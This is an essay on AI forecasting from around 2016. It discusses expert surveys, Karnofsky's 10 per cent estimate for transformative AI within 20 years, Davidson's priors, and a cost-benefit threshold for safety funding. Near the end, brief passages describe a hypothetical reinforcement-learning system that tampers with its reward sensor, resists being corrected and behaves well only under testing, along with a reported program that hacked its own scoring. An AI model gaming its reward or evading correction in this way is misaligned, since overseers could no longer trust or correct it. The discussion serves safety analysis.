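The dispute that best shows the difference between the two questions began with a poll by Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a member of the Stanford panel. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who had been honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and its only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

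| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He combined the last two rows to get the 92.5 per cent of fellows who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, and he described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But in an interview with Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more.

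Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when AI would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the field's most prominent worriers as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom, the main target of Etzioni's article, thought the dates in his own expert surveys were if anything too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts expected them to be more than 25 years away.

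The argument against Etzioni's conclusion is mostly that 25 years is not too far ahead to plan for. Neither side said how likely superintelligence was within those 25 years, and that probability can't be worked out from the poll.

If each fellow ticked the box that contained their median date, the poll is consistent with an average probability of superintelligence within 25 years anywhere from about 4 to about 54 per cent. The 6 who chose 10 to 25 years must give it at least a 50 per cent chance, and the other 74 must give it at most 50 per cent. The average across all 80 is lowest if the 6 give exactly 50 per cent and everyone else gives zero, and highest if the 6 are certain and everyone else gives 50 per cent. Even if the 20 who answered "never" meant that superintelligence is impossible, the maximum falls only to about 41 per cent.

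If all 80 fellows had believed there was a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and had answered with their best guess, none would have ticked either of the first two boxes. Etzioni's result would have been even more one-sided, even though each fellow put the odds at twice Karnofsky's minimum, over a slightly longer period.

The answer boxes make this worse by grouping together fellows with very different forecasts. According to Carmichael's article, many fellows would have chosen "several centuries" if Etzioni had offered it. A fellow with a median of 30 years and a fellow with a median of 500 both had to tick "more than 25 years". On a lognormal curve with a spread of 1.5, the chance of arrival within 25 years is about 45 per cent for the first and about 2 per cent for the second.

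Etzioni's poll is good evidence against the idea, which he blamed on news coverage, that leading AI researchers thought superintelligence was probably close. A forecaster who put the chance within 25 years at 80 per cent would have to explain why only 6 of 80 fellows thought it likely that soon. Dafoe and Russell also gave too little weight to the "never" answers when they called the results "entirely consistent" with those that Bostrom cites. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents answered "never", while only 7 of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's poll did so for their 50 per cent date. The gap is large, though superintelligence is a much higher bar than HLMI, which may explain it.

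One can also get a crude probability from the poll by picking a fellow at random and treating their answer as correct. This gives a 7.5 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years, or roughly 5 or 6 per cent within 20. The method is weak because it treats disagreement between people as if it were each person's own uncertainty. But Etzioni presented the poll as reassuring, and even this reading of it gives a figure well above Karnofsky's firm minimum of 1 per cent, for a far more demanding event than transformative AI.

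Dafoe and Russell made the same kind of slip as Etzioni when they suggested that his headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable", though they may have been teasing him. A respondent who ticked "more than 25 years" was giving a best guess, and could still have thought there was a 40 per cent chance that superintelligence would never come.

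Etzioni's response of 2 November 2016 was friendly. He apologised for having quoted a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and left the remaining disagreements to be settled over time. He later turned to the question of which events would show that AGI was near. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists his candidates, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Someone who trusts such signs does not need a date or a probability, as long as the signs appear early enough to finish preparing in time.

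### How far the change went

Statements about the future from these years differ in the event they describe, the period they cover, and whether they include a number.

| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Transformative AI | 20 years | At least 10% |
| Dewey, 2017 | Transformative AI | To 2036 | More than 10% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | Serious catastrophe from machine intelligence | 100 years | 1 to 10% |
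| Brockman of OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | Near term | Cannot rule it out |
| Holdren and Smith for the National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Broad human-level intelligence | 20 years | "Very unlikely" |
| Stone and colleagues, September 2016 | Threat to humankind | "Imminent" | No cause for concern |

Only Karnofsky and Dewey gave a probability that transformative AI would arrive within about 20 years, and Dewey worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran. The others whose arguments came closest to theirs mostly belonged to the same circle. Open Philanthropy had also made one of its biggest grants in the area to Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley. So one funder and a few writers close to it began to argue this way, but the wider field of AI did not. The change had more practical effect than the number of people involved would suggest because, as Dewey remarked in 2017,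 few other funders had entered the area.

The people who ran expert surveys had been collecting the relevant probabilities all along. Müller and Bostrom had asked for the year by which respondents saw a 10 per cent chance of AGI, and AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of researchers. But readers usually came away with a single number of years. In the 2016 survey, for example, the combined forecast was 30 years for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 for those who had studied in North America. A reader could not tell from these figures what chance either group gave to AGI within the next 20 years.

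## The evidence offered for 10 per cent

Karnofsky reached his figure after about a year of investigation. His post starts with expert surveys and computing trends because he expected readers to look for those first, but he says he gave them little weight. He relied more on recent progress in deep learning, and most of all on long discussions with a few researchers about what AI still could not do.

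### Surveys and computing trends

Respondents to the TOP100 poll, the only survey Karnofsky thought much of, gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 20 years of 2016. He complained that they had answered off the cuff, and also listed reasons why such polls might err in either direction. People who agree to answer questions about human-level AI may be unusually keen on it and so give dates that are too early. They may also give dates that are too late, because they extrapolate from the field's past pace without allowing for its growth. DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab and OpenAI had all started since 2010, and OpenAI's funders alone had committed $1 billion.

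He also worried that a survey average gives everyone's answer equal weight. If two or three approaches are general enough to produce transformative AI, the people working on them may know something the rest of the field does not, and averaging will dilute their answers. The point is fair, but it also helps him justify relying on a few deep learning researchers, as he goes on to do, and enthusiasts for any approach could say the same.

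The computing trend that interested Karnofsky was the price of processing power equal to a human brain's. Muehlhauser had collected widely differing estimates for him. One method implied that this much power was already on sale for about $3 an hour. Another implied that it would become cheaper than a worker paid $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055, and a third gave 2042 to 2087. Karnofsky concluded that the hardware might already exist and had a reasonable chance of existing within 20 years. He would have thought about the whole question quite differently if it had clearly been several decades away. The trend could therefore have lowered his estimate a good deal, but it could do little to raise it, because nobody knew what software to run.

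### Deep learning up to early 2016

Deep learning is a general way of fitting very complex statistical models to data, and by 2016 it had produced several results that researchers had not expected so soon. In the best-known image-recognition contest, the winning team's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010, before anyone there used deep learning, to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained human. On a standard speech test, the transcription error rate fell from about 24 per cent in 2011 to about 8 per cent in 2015. One system learned to play many Atari games at roughly human level without special tuning for each game. In March 2016, two months before Karnofsky's post, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four games out of five.

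Dewey drew up this list for Karnofsky, picking results that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers. The list is good evidence that AI had beaten expectations in several areas, but poor evidence about the field's average pace, because this criterion excluded disappointing results. Karnofsky himself thought it debatable whether AlphaGo's win should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind it. He also noted that deep learning had not often matched humans beyond tasks such as labelling images, and that researchers had struggled to combine it with logical reasoning.

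### A few general methods or many special ones

The breadth of these results mattered to Karnofsky at least as much as their speed, because it was relevant to a disagreement about how AI research would go. Many people he spoke to assumed that every intellectual activity needs its own kind of algorithm, so an artificial scientist would need separate methods for reading papers, choosing questions, designing experiments and writing up the results. If so, AI would advance through a very long series of specialised insights, and 20 years would probably not be enough. Other people suspected that the brain uses a small set of algorithms repeatedly, with minor changes. In that case, a few general methods might bring rapid progress on almost everything at once.

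Karnofsky thought the state of neuroscience and AI research was compatible with both views. Most of AI's past progress seemed to fit the first, while deep learning seemed closer to the second. He called it a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would beat humans in enough domains to be transformative.

To turn this possibility into a probability, suppose w is the probability that a few general methods are enough, and a is the chance that researchers would find and develop them within 20 years if so. If the chance is close to zero when those methods are not enough, the total is about w × a. That comes to 10 per cent if w is 50 per cent and a is 20 per cent, or if w is 25 per cent and a is 40 per cent. Karnofsky published neither number, and a reader could reasonably choose lower ones. But with w at 25 per cent, the total falls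 below his firm minimum of 1 per cent only if a is below 4 per cent, and putting a that low takes a lot of confidence about research that nobody has done yet.

### The core open problems

To get a better idea of how much was missing, Karnofsky consulted three technical advisers: Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Over several months they worked on a document about "core open problems" in AI, their term for kinds of reasoning that seem important and that humans can do, but that researchers had not managed to reproduce. They also discussed which lines of research might conceivably solve each problem. Open Philanthropy then held a meeting at its offices with the three advisers and three other early-career researchers from universities and industry, and all six kept refining the document together.

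Karnofsky came away from these discussions thinking that the list of problems was not clearly a long one and that some of the problems might share a solution. Many might yield to further improvement of deep learning. None clearly required a large number of major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the human brain. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where people could already point to several hard steps, some with long delays for experiments and regulators. One of the open problems, unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), might prove very hard and slow the whole field, but he saw no reason to expect this confidently.

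He then reported that an "aggregated picture" of the six researchers' views would point to a probability of 10 per cent or more for transformative AI within 20 years. This is the most direct support for his figure in the post, but it is hard to interpret because he did not give the individual estimates or explain how he had combined them. If one researcher said 50 per cent and the other five said 2 per cent, the mean would be 10 per cent, though five of the six would be far below it. The six had also worked through the problems together, so their estimates were not independent.

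Still, this came closer to providing what he had found lacking in the surveys, because the researchers had broken the question into parts and spent months on it. He would have liked to do the same with leading researchers from many parts of AI, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds after seeing one another's reasons. He doubted they would give up the time, and thought the exercise might take years if they did.

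### Whether a lack of named obstacles justifies a floor

Karnofsky mainly argued that none of the evidence supported a probability below 10 per cent, rather than that it pointed to a particular number. He wrote that a lower probability "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time".

This inference is weak on its own, because a lack of support for figures below 10 per cent is not support for higher ones. One could equally have said that no class of evidence ruled out 5 per cent. Karnofsky acknowledged that being unable to prove a probability very low is not enough to show that it is reasonably high. But he argued that his investigation could have led him to a much lower figure if the advisers had found more problems, or more varied ones, or had given lower odds. He also did not assign 10 per cent to everything that sounded possible. He gave two examples of developments that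 he put at 5 per cent or less over the same 20 years: stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat, and an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers reaching the market.

How much a search that finds no clear obstacle should change someone's estimate depends on how likely that result would be even if the technology were far away. Someone might start at 5 per cent and assume that, if transformative AI were coming within 20 years, the search would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no clear obstacle. The result should then raise their estimate to at least 10 per cent only if that chance is about 43 per cent or lower when transformative AI is further away. If it is 80 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 5.6 per cent.

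There are reasons to think the second case is closer to the truth. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s also saw few obstacles. Muehlhauser's *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) cites histories in which they treated their ignorance of how humans think as a minor problem they would solve in a few years, and in which some believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. They were held up largely by problems they had not yet recognised as difficult. People can list the hard steps in growing meat because they understand fairly well what the process has to do. A short list of problems in AI might mean that the goal was near, or that nobody understood intelligence well enough to write a longer one. Karnofsky thought it "highly possible" that there were many core problems the six researchers had not thought of.

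The lack of obstacles is therefore decent evidence against confidently claiming that transformative AI could not arrive by 2036. It is much weaker evidence that the probability was 10 per cent rather than 4 per cent, and for that Karnofsky had to rely on his advisers' judgement.

Karnofsky accepted that anyone who predicts an event as large as the industrial revolution carries a "reasonably high" burden of proof. He did not think the burden was overwhelming, because two transitions of that size had already happened within 10,000 years and each had arguably made another more likely. He added that surveys implied at least a 90 per cent chance of such an event well within the next 200 years.

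These considerations give very different starting probabilities for a 20-year period. Two transitions in 10,000 years imply about 0.4 per cent. One in the past 300 years implies about 6 or 7 per cent, though that window was chosen to include the industrial revolution, which raises the figure. A 90 per cent chance over 200 years implies about 21 per cent if the rate is constant, but this gives the surveys more weight than Karnofsky gave them elsewhere. Someone starting at 0.4 per cent would need strong evidence to reach 10 per cent, while the 21 per cent estimate already exceeds it.

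### The objection from past false alarms

Karnofsky sometimes heard that AI researchers had raised false alarms before, so people should heavily discount what they said now. He had asked Muehlhauser to look into this, and Muehlhauser found one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

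Other famous examples are weaker than they look. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains obvious errors. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were narrow programs for commercial use.

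Karnofsky replied that one false alarm is not much of a pattern. He admitted there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts at the time. He was willing to discount researchers' views somewhat, because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field, but he thought the history gave little reason to discount them further.

This argument is only partly convincing. If experts had widely expected human-level AI within a few decades only once before, and were wrong, their record is short but not encouraging. Their caution after 1973 meant fewer failed predictions, but it did not show that they could recognise when human-level AI was close.

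A better reply is that past disappointments count heavily against people who say that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, but only slightly against people who say that it might. Somebody who had given transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each of the three 20-year periods from 1956 to 2016 would have seen an outcome, three failures, that had a probability of about 73 per cent on their forecast. For somebody who had given 50 per cent each time, the probability of that outcome would have been only 12.5 per cent.

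### What outsiders could not check

Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince many people. Readers could look up the surveys and trends themselves, and he thought experts would mostly accept his neutral position on general and special methods. But the core open problems mattered most, and he had not published the list. He wrote that even with the list, an outsider would struggle to judge whether the problems were the right ones. He could think of no way to reach the same view except to become an expert or build similar trust with some experts.

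Karnofsky also disclosed that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They were relatively junior and did not represent the field. In the companion post, he acknowledged that his advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views too much.

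Open Philanthropy tried to get views from outside this circle. Over about two months it requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, especially likely critics, and held 25 of them. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior people at private labs. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he expected and came away slightly more positive about the cause. However, a few prominent researchers who he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the risks of AI. He had also discussed his high-level conclusions about timing with a significant number of researchers, and reported few signs that they found his view "clearly unreasonable". That is a low standard, since a researcher who privately put the chance at 3 per cent could easily have let 10 per cent pass in a short conversation.

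### How the answer moved with the question

A much larger survey was starting just as Karnofsky published. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of the individual forecasts was a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45.

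This seems to support Karnofsky comfortably, but the team had also varied the wording. Some respondents answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before being asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both events, half the respondents gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers.

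| Event | Asked for the year | Asked for the chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 10% within 15 years, 50% within 40 | 10% |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 10% within 50 years, 50% within 90 | 0.01% |

The median respondent rated full automation a thousand times less likely than HLMI within 20 years, although full automation should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Even for HLMI alone, a straight line through the first set of answers gives about an 18 per cent chance within 20 years, while those who gave a probability directly said 10 per cent.

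The low answers are awkward for Karnofsky. His chief complaint about surveys was that respondents did not break the question into parts, and the questions about jobs pushed them a little way towards doing so. The resulting figure was below both of his minimums. In May 2016 he had also said that he could not find a class of evidence that supported a probability under 10 per cent, and these answers are one, though he had allowed that enough effort might turn up such a justification within a year.

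But full automation is much more demanding than transformative AI, which could come from AI doing only about half of the world's work. The median respondents gave a 60 per cent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 20 years, and 75 per cent for truck drivers. The job closest to Karnofsky's science test is AI researcher, for which the median answer was 1 per cent, the same as his firm minimum.

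The method of averaging mattered almost as much as the wording. For full automation, Grace and colleagues got a 10 per cent chance within 20 years because they took the mean of the individual forecasts, and a minority who thought it fairly likely raised that mean. The same survey can give anything from 0.01 to nearly 20 per cent for two events that should be almost the same, so it is poor evidence that the probability is either above or below 10 per cent. The survey was also not wholly independent, since Open Philanthropy was among its funders.

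### Davidson's estimate from general priors

In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of AGI while ignoring almost everything people knew about AI. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then calculated how likely that person should think AGI was by the end of 2036, a date he chose so that readers could compare the result with Karnofsky's claim.

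His starting point was a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant chance of success. If the chance of success in the first year of trying is 1 in X, and n years have then passed without success, the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's own version sets X at 2, which means an even chance of success in the first year. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 16/81 chance of AGI in the next 16 years, or about 20 per cent. But the same assumption implies a 91 per cent chance of AGI within the first ten years of research, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

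Davidson therefore chose X by looking at other technologies, including ambitious but feasible goals that a serious scientific field was trying to reach. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 per cent. He then repeated the calculation, measuring effort by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of by years. Both were rising fast, so a large share of all the effort made by 2036 would fall in the remaining years. This raised the central estimate to 8 per cent for researchers and 15 per cent for computing power. After combining these approaches and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18.

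Under the simple version of the formula, in 2016, after 60 years without AGI and looking 20 years ahead, Karnofsky would have needed an X of no more than 121 to reach 10 per cent, but could have reached 1 per cent with an X as high as 1,921. On this approach, every value Davidson favoured supports the 1 per cent claim, but the 10 per cent claim depends on a fairly optimistic choice of X.

The years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. With X at 300, the chance of success in a 16-year period is 5.1 per cent at the start and 4.2 per cent after 64 failed years. To reach a much lower figure, someone would have to assume from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries, or use specific evidence about AI, which Davidson deliberately left out.

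Davidson's 8 per cent covers only 16 years, and at a constant rate it would be about 10 per cent over 20. It is also an estimate for AGI, and transformative AI might come sooner. But the agreement with Karnofsky is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Davidson worked for the organisation that had made the claim and set some of his inputs partly by asking whether the resulting probabilities looked reasonable.

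### Karnofsky's 2021 reply on the burden of proof

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021) used Davidson's result to answer people who found the idea too wild. He thought this a reasonable first reaction, and had shared it. He suggested that it usually rests on a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, when someone says their start-up will be the next Google, the listener thinks of all the start-ups that were not. Each such way of looking at a claim gives a starting probability, and one can then ask how much evidence it would take to overcome that.

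Davidson's estimates were somewhat lower than Karnofsky's own. Karnofsky concluded that more specific evidence about AI did not have to account for an enormous difference between them. This conclusion is more convincing for 2036, where the difference is small, than for 2060, where Davidson's central estimate was 13 per cent and Karnofsky's was about 50.

Karnofsky found the objection from economic growth harder to answer. The world economy had grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. Transformative AI would imply growth many times faster, and the statistics did not yet show any such acceleration. He answered that growth had mostly accelerated over the longer run of history, and that one projection of this trend gave explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But he granted that the objection made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, the period the 10 per cent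 claim covers.

In a companion essay, Karnofsky conceded that no expert consensus supported the claim, though he knew of none against it, and he agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He did not want to wait for a proper field of AI forecasting, because that could take decades and transformative AI might come first. He also warned against relying only on AI researchers, comparing this to asking solar energy or oil companies to predict climate change. This sensible warning also applies to his own use of six AI researchers in 2016, even though those six had thought about the question much harder than most.

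By 2025 the main complaint was instead that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been too long. Yudkowsky made it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), arguing that conceding a 10 per cent chance by 2036 was no excuse. One person in the discussion that followed called the part of the 2016 post about general methods and open problems "pretty prescient". Karnofsky, who by then thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031, replied by quoting what he had written in November 2021, which he said also described his view for several years before that. He had written that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40 or 50 per cent, but would struggle to understand anyone who put it below 10 or above 50.

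## How a probability becomes a reason to act now

Even if transformative AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, a funder deciding whether to spend money on preparing for it would have to weigh that probability against the cost, the size of the possible loss and the difference that preparing would make. Few people carry an umbrella for a 10 per cent chance of rain, but a doctor may test for a heart attack at much lower odds, because the test is cheap and a missed heart attack can be fatal.

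### The threshold formula

Let p be the early-arrival probability. If AI does arrive early, there is some chance that it leads to a catastrophe, and r is the amount by which a given piece of work cuts that chance. V is the loss that the catastrophe would cause and C is the cost of the work, both in dollars. On average the work prevents a loss of p × r × V, so it is worth doing when

p × r × V > C

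or, dividing both sides by r × V, when

p > C / (r × V)

The right-hand side of the last line is the probability threshold.

A research programme might cost $100 million and aim to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, somewhat more than the whole world produced in 2016. If the programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, then r × V is $10 billion and the threshold is 1 per cent. The programme therefore breaks even at Karnofsky's firm minimum of 1 per cent, and at a 10 per cent chance of early arrival its expected benefit is $1 billion, ten times the cost. But if r is only 1 in a million, r × V is $100 million, the same as the cost, and the threshold is 100 per cent, so the programme would break even only if AI were certain to arrive early.

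In this formula, r is the absolute reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If early AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a programme that reduces that risk by one five-hundredth has an r of 1 in 10,000. Since r cannot be larger than the original risk, someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly be safe should assign a very low r to all safety work.

The two versions of the programme make the same assumptions about when AGI will arrive, yet only one is worth funding. Estimates of 2 per cent and 50 per cent for p differ by a factor of 25, but sensible people can disagree about r by a factor of a hundred or more, because nobody has ever seen safety research prevent an AI catastrophe. Once both sides accept that p is at least a few per cent, they will usually learn more by arguing about whether the work would help than about when AGI will come.

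### A threshold for each action

There is no single probability at which people should start taking AGI seriously, because C and r describe a particular piece of work. In the invented examples below, V is always $100 trillion.

| Action | Cost | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers for several years | $2 million | 1 in a million | 2% |
| A large research programme | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
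| The same programme, if it is much less useful | $100 million | 1 in a million | 100% |
| A long worldwide halt to AI research | $5 trillion | 1 in 10 | 50% |

Someone who puts p at 10 per cent should pay for the two researchers and oppose the halt. These positions are consistent because the halt, though by far the most effective action in the table, also costs far more. Karnofsky's 10 per cent is therefore a minimum for p, not a threshold itself, and he could compare it with the threshold for whatever he was thinking of funding.

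Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* picks out a joke about the two sides of the debate. The "skeptics" want to "get a couple of bright people to start working on preliminary aspects", without panicking or banning AI research. The "believers" want exactly the same, but mention not panicking first. The joke is a little generous to the sceptics, since some of them thought that even a couple of bright people would be wasting their time. But it fairly describes how people with very different forecasts can all think AGI is likely enough to justify an action that takes little effort.

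### If AI comes later

So far the formula treats work as worthless if AI arrives after the 20 years are up. Most preparation would keep some of its value, so let s be the cut in the chance of catastrophe if AI does not arrive early, averaged over all the later dates and the possibility that it never comes. The work is now worth doing when

p × r × V + (1 − p) × s × V > C

In this example, the $100 million programme still has an r of 1 in 10,000, and s is 1 in 500,000. Its expected benefit is $200 million, twice its cost, even if early arrival is impossible. If p is 10 per cent, the benefit rises to $1.18 billion, nearly twelve times the cost.

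A funder with a limited budget has to consider whether a cause is better than the alternatives, as well as whether it is worth its cost. If the alternatives return five times their cost, the programme in this example beats them once p is above about 3 per cent. Karnofsky could therefore consistently hold that AI risk would have been worth funding even with a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though at a lower priority.

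In 2016, Karnofsky expected the cause to take up a great deal of Open Philanthropy's senior staff time and saw few grants that were ready to make, so money was not the main constraint. He normally preferred causes that needed less senior staff time and had more grants ready. C should therefore include what those staff would otherwise have achieved.

### Karnofsky's case for making AI risk a priority

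His companion post of May 2016 set out the case using Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes, together with its willingness to accept a high chance of failure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI has a nontrivial chance of arriving within 20 years and could lead to a global catastrophe, so the cause is extremely important.
2. Few people work on the risks and few funders support them, so the cause is neglected.
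3. Some useful work can be done now, so the cause is reasonably tractable.
4. A funder in Open Philanthropy's position should take large risks when the possible benefits are large enough.
5. Open Philanthropy should therefore make AI risk a major priority this year.

The first premise supplies p and V. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than in the US policy causes he had looked at that they more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount. That discount divides the benefit by only ten, while the stakes might differ by far more. He worried mainly about two kinds of catastrophe. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse technologies that AI had made possible, which he thought could do nearly limitless damage. Or a very capable system might pursue the wrong goal and cause a global accident. He did not think such an accident was very likely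 overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but he could imagine changing his mind within a year or two.

Neglectedness matters because it affects r. When few people work on a problem, one more can often take up something important that nobody else has tried. In 2016 few organisations worked on AI risk, and they had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk, who had provided most of the money for a three-year grant programme on AI safety, was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no private funder on a similar scale. But he admitted that well-funded AI labs might do all the necessary work themselves, in which case Open Philanthropy's grants would have added nothing.

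Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. The 20-year horizon had already eased his worry that early technical work would become irrelevant, and conversations about particular technical problems eased it further. One involved reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player gets its reward from the game score and can only press the controls. A much more capable system acting in the outside world might discover that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward, and then try to stop anyone from changing it back. Only a sophisticated system with a lot of access to the world could do this, so a system might pass every test and misbehave only after people started to rely on it.

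Karnofsky thought that research on such problems might produce solutions, or at least progress towards them. He also thought it would attract people with strong technical backgrounds to the subject, which he considered valuable even if the research itself proved useless. This is a sensible hedge when nobody knows what future AI will look like, but it makes the third premise hard to test, because a funder can always defend a failed project by saying that it trained somebody.

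He also worried that the work might do harm. Publicity about AI risk had already contributed to some inaccurate media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. In the formula, r could therefore be negative. Suppose a programme has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 5,000 and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its average r is 1 in 25,000, and the threshold for spending $100 million on it is 2.5 per cent. If the chance of cutting the risk were 80 per cent and the chance of raising it 20 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 per cent.

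The fourth premise is stronger than it might seem. If p is 10 per cent and r is 1 in 10,000, the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe caused by early AI. The 10 per cent is only the chance that the work becomes relevant within 20 years. A funder who accepts these odds should expect never to know whether the programme made a difference.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars because he thought work on the problem would not yet be productive, though the comparison is usually quoted as a claim about dates. In an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he allowed that people might one day be dying of pollution on an overcrowded Mars, but said he wasn't helping them because "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also thought that human-level AI would need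 significantly different algorithms from those of the time. Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, two months before Karnofsky's posts.

So Ng was arguing both that p was low and that r was close to zero. The claim about r is more troublesome for Karnofsky because, if it is right, he could prove that AGI had a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and still have nothing worth funding. Ng's two claims support each other, though, because early work is more likely to stay relevant if AGI comes soon. Anyone who raises their estimate of p therefore has some reason to raise r too.

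In October 2019, Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that when to worry depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong Mars comparison. People were already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so the situation was more like preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

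Like the comparison with alien visitors, this counters the view that a distant problem can always wait, but it doesn't help much in estimating r. Engineers know what an asteroid is and could start designing ways to deflect one, and they know what is in the Martian atmosphere. Ng's complaint was that nobody had comparable knowledge of advanced AI. Answering him requires naming some work that would help even though the final design is unknown.

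Scott Alexander tried to turn probabilities into a reason to act now in a 2015 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was over 95 per cent confident in each of three claims: that people would eventually build human-level AI unless they destroyed themselves first, that AI would then go far beyond human level, and that human survival would eventually depend on its goals. He was only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was possible now, and similarly unsure that it would be unwise to put it off. His readers mostly shared these doubts. As an example of research attempted too early, they asked him to imagine Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945, and suggested that Turing might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

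Alexander answered that the task in 2015 was to understand the problem, and that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for an AI built in 2075. Some of the difficulties affect whole classes of minds. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. He also recalled hearing of a program that was supposed to evolve useful code but evolved code that hacked its own scoring system. People can study this pattern before they know how a future AI will work, as long as that AI learns from some kind of reward.

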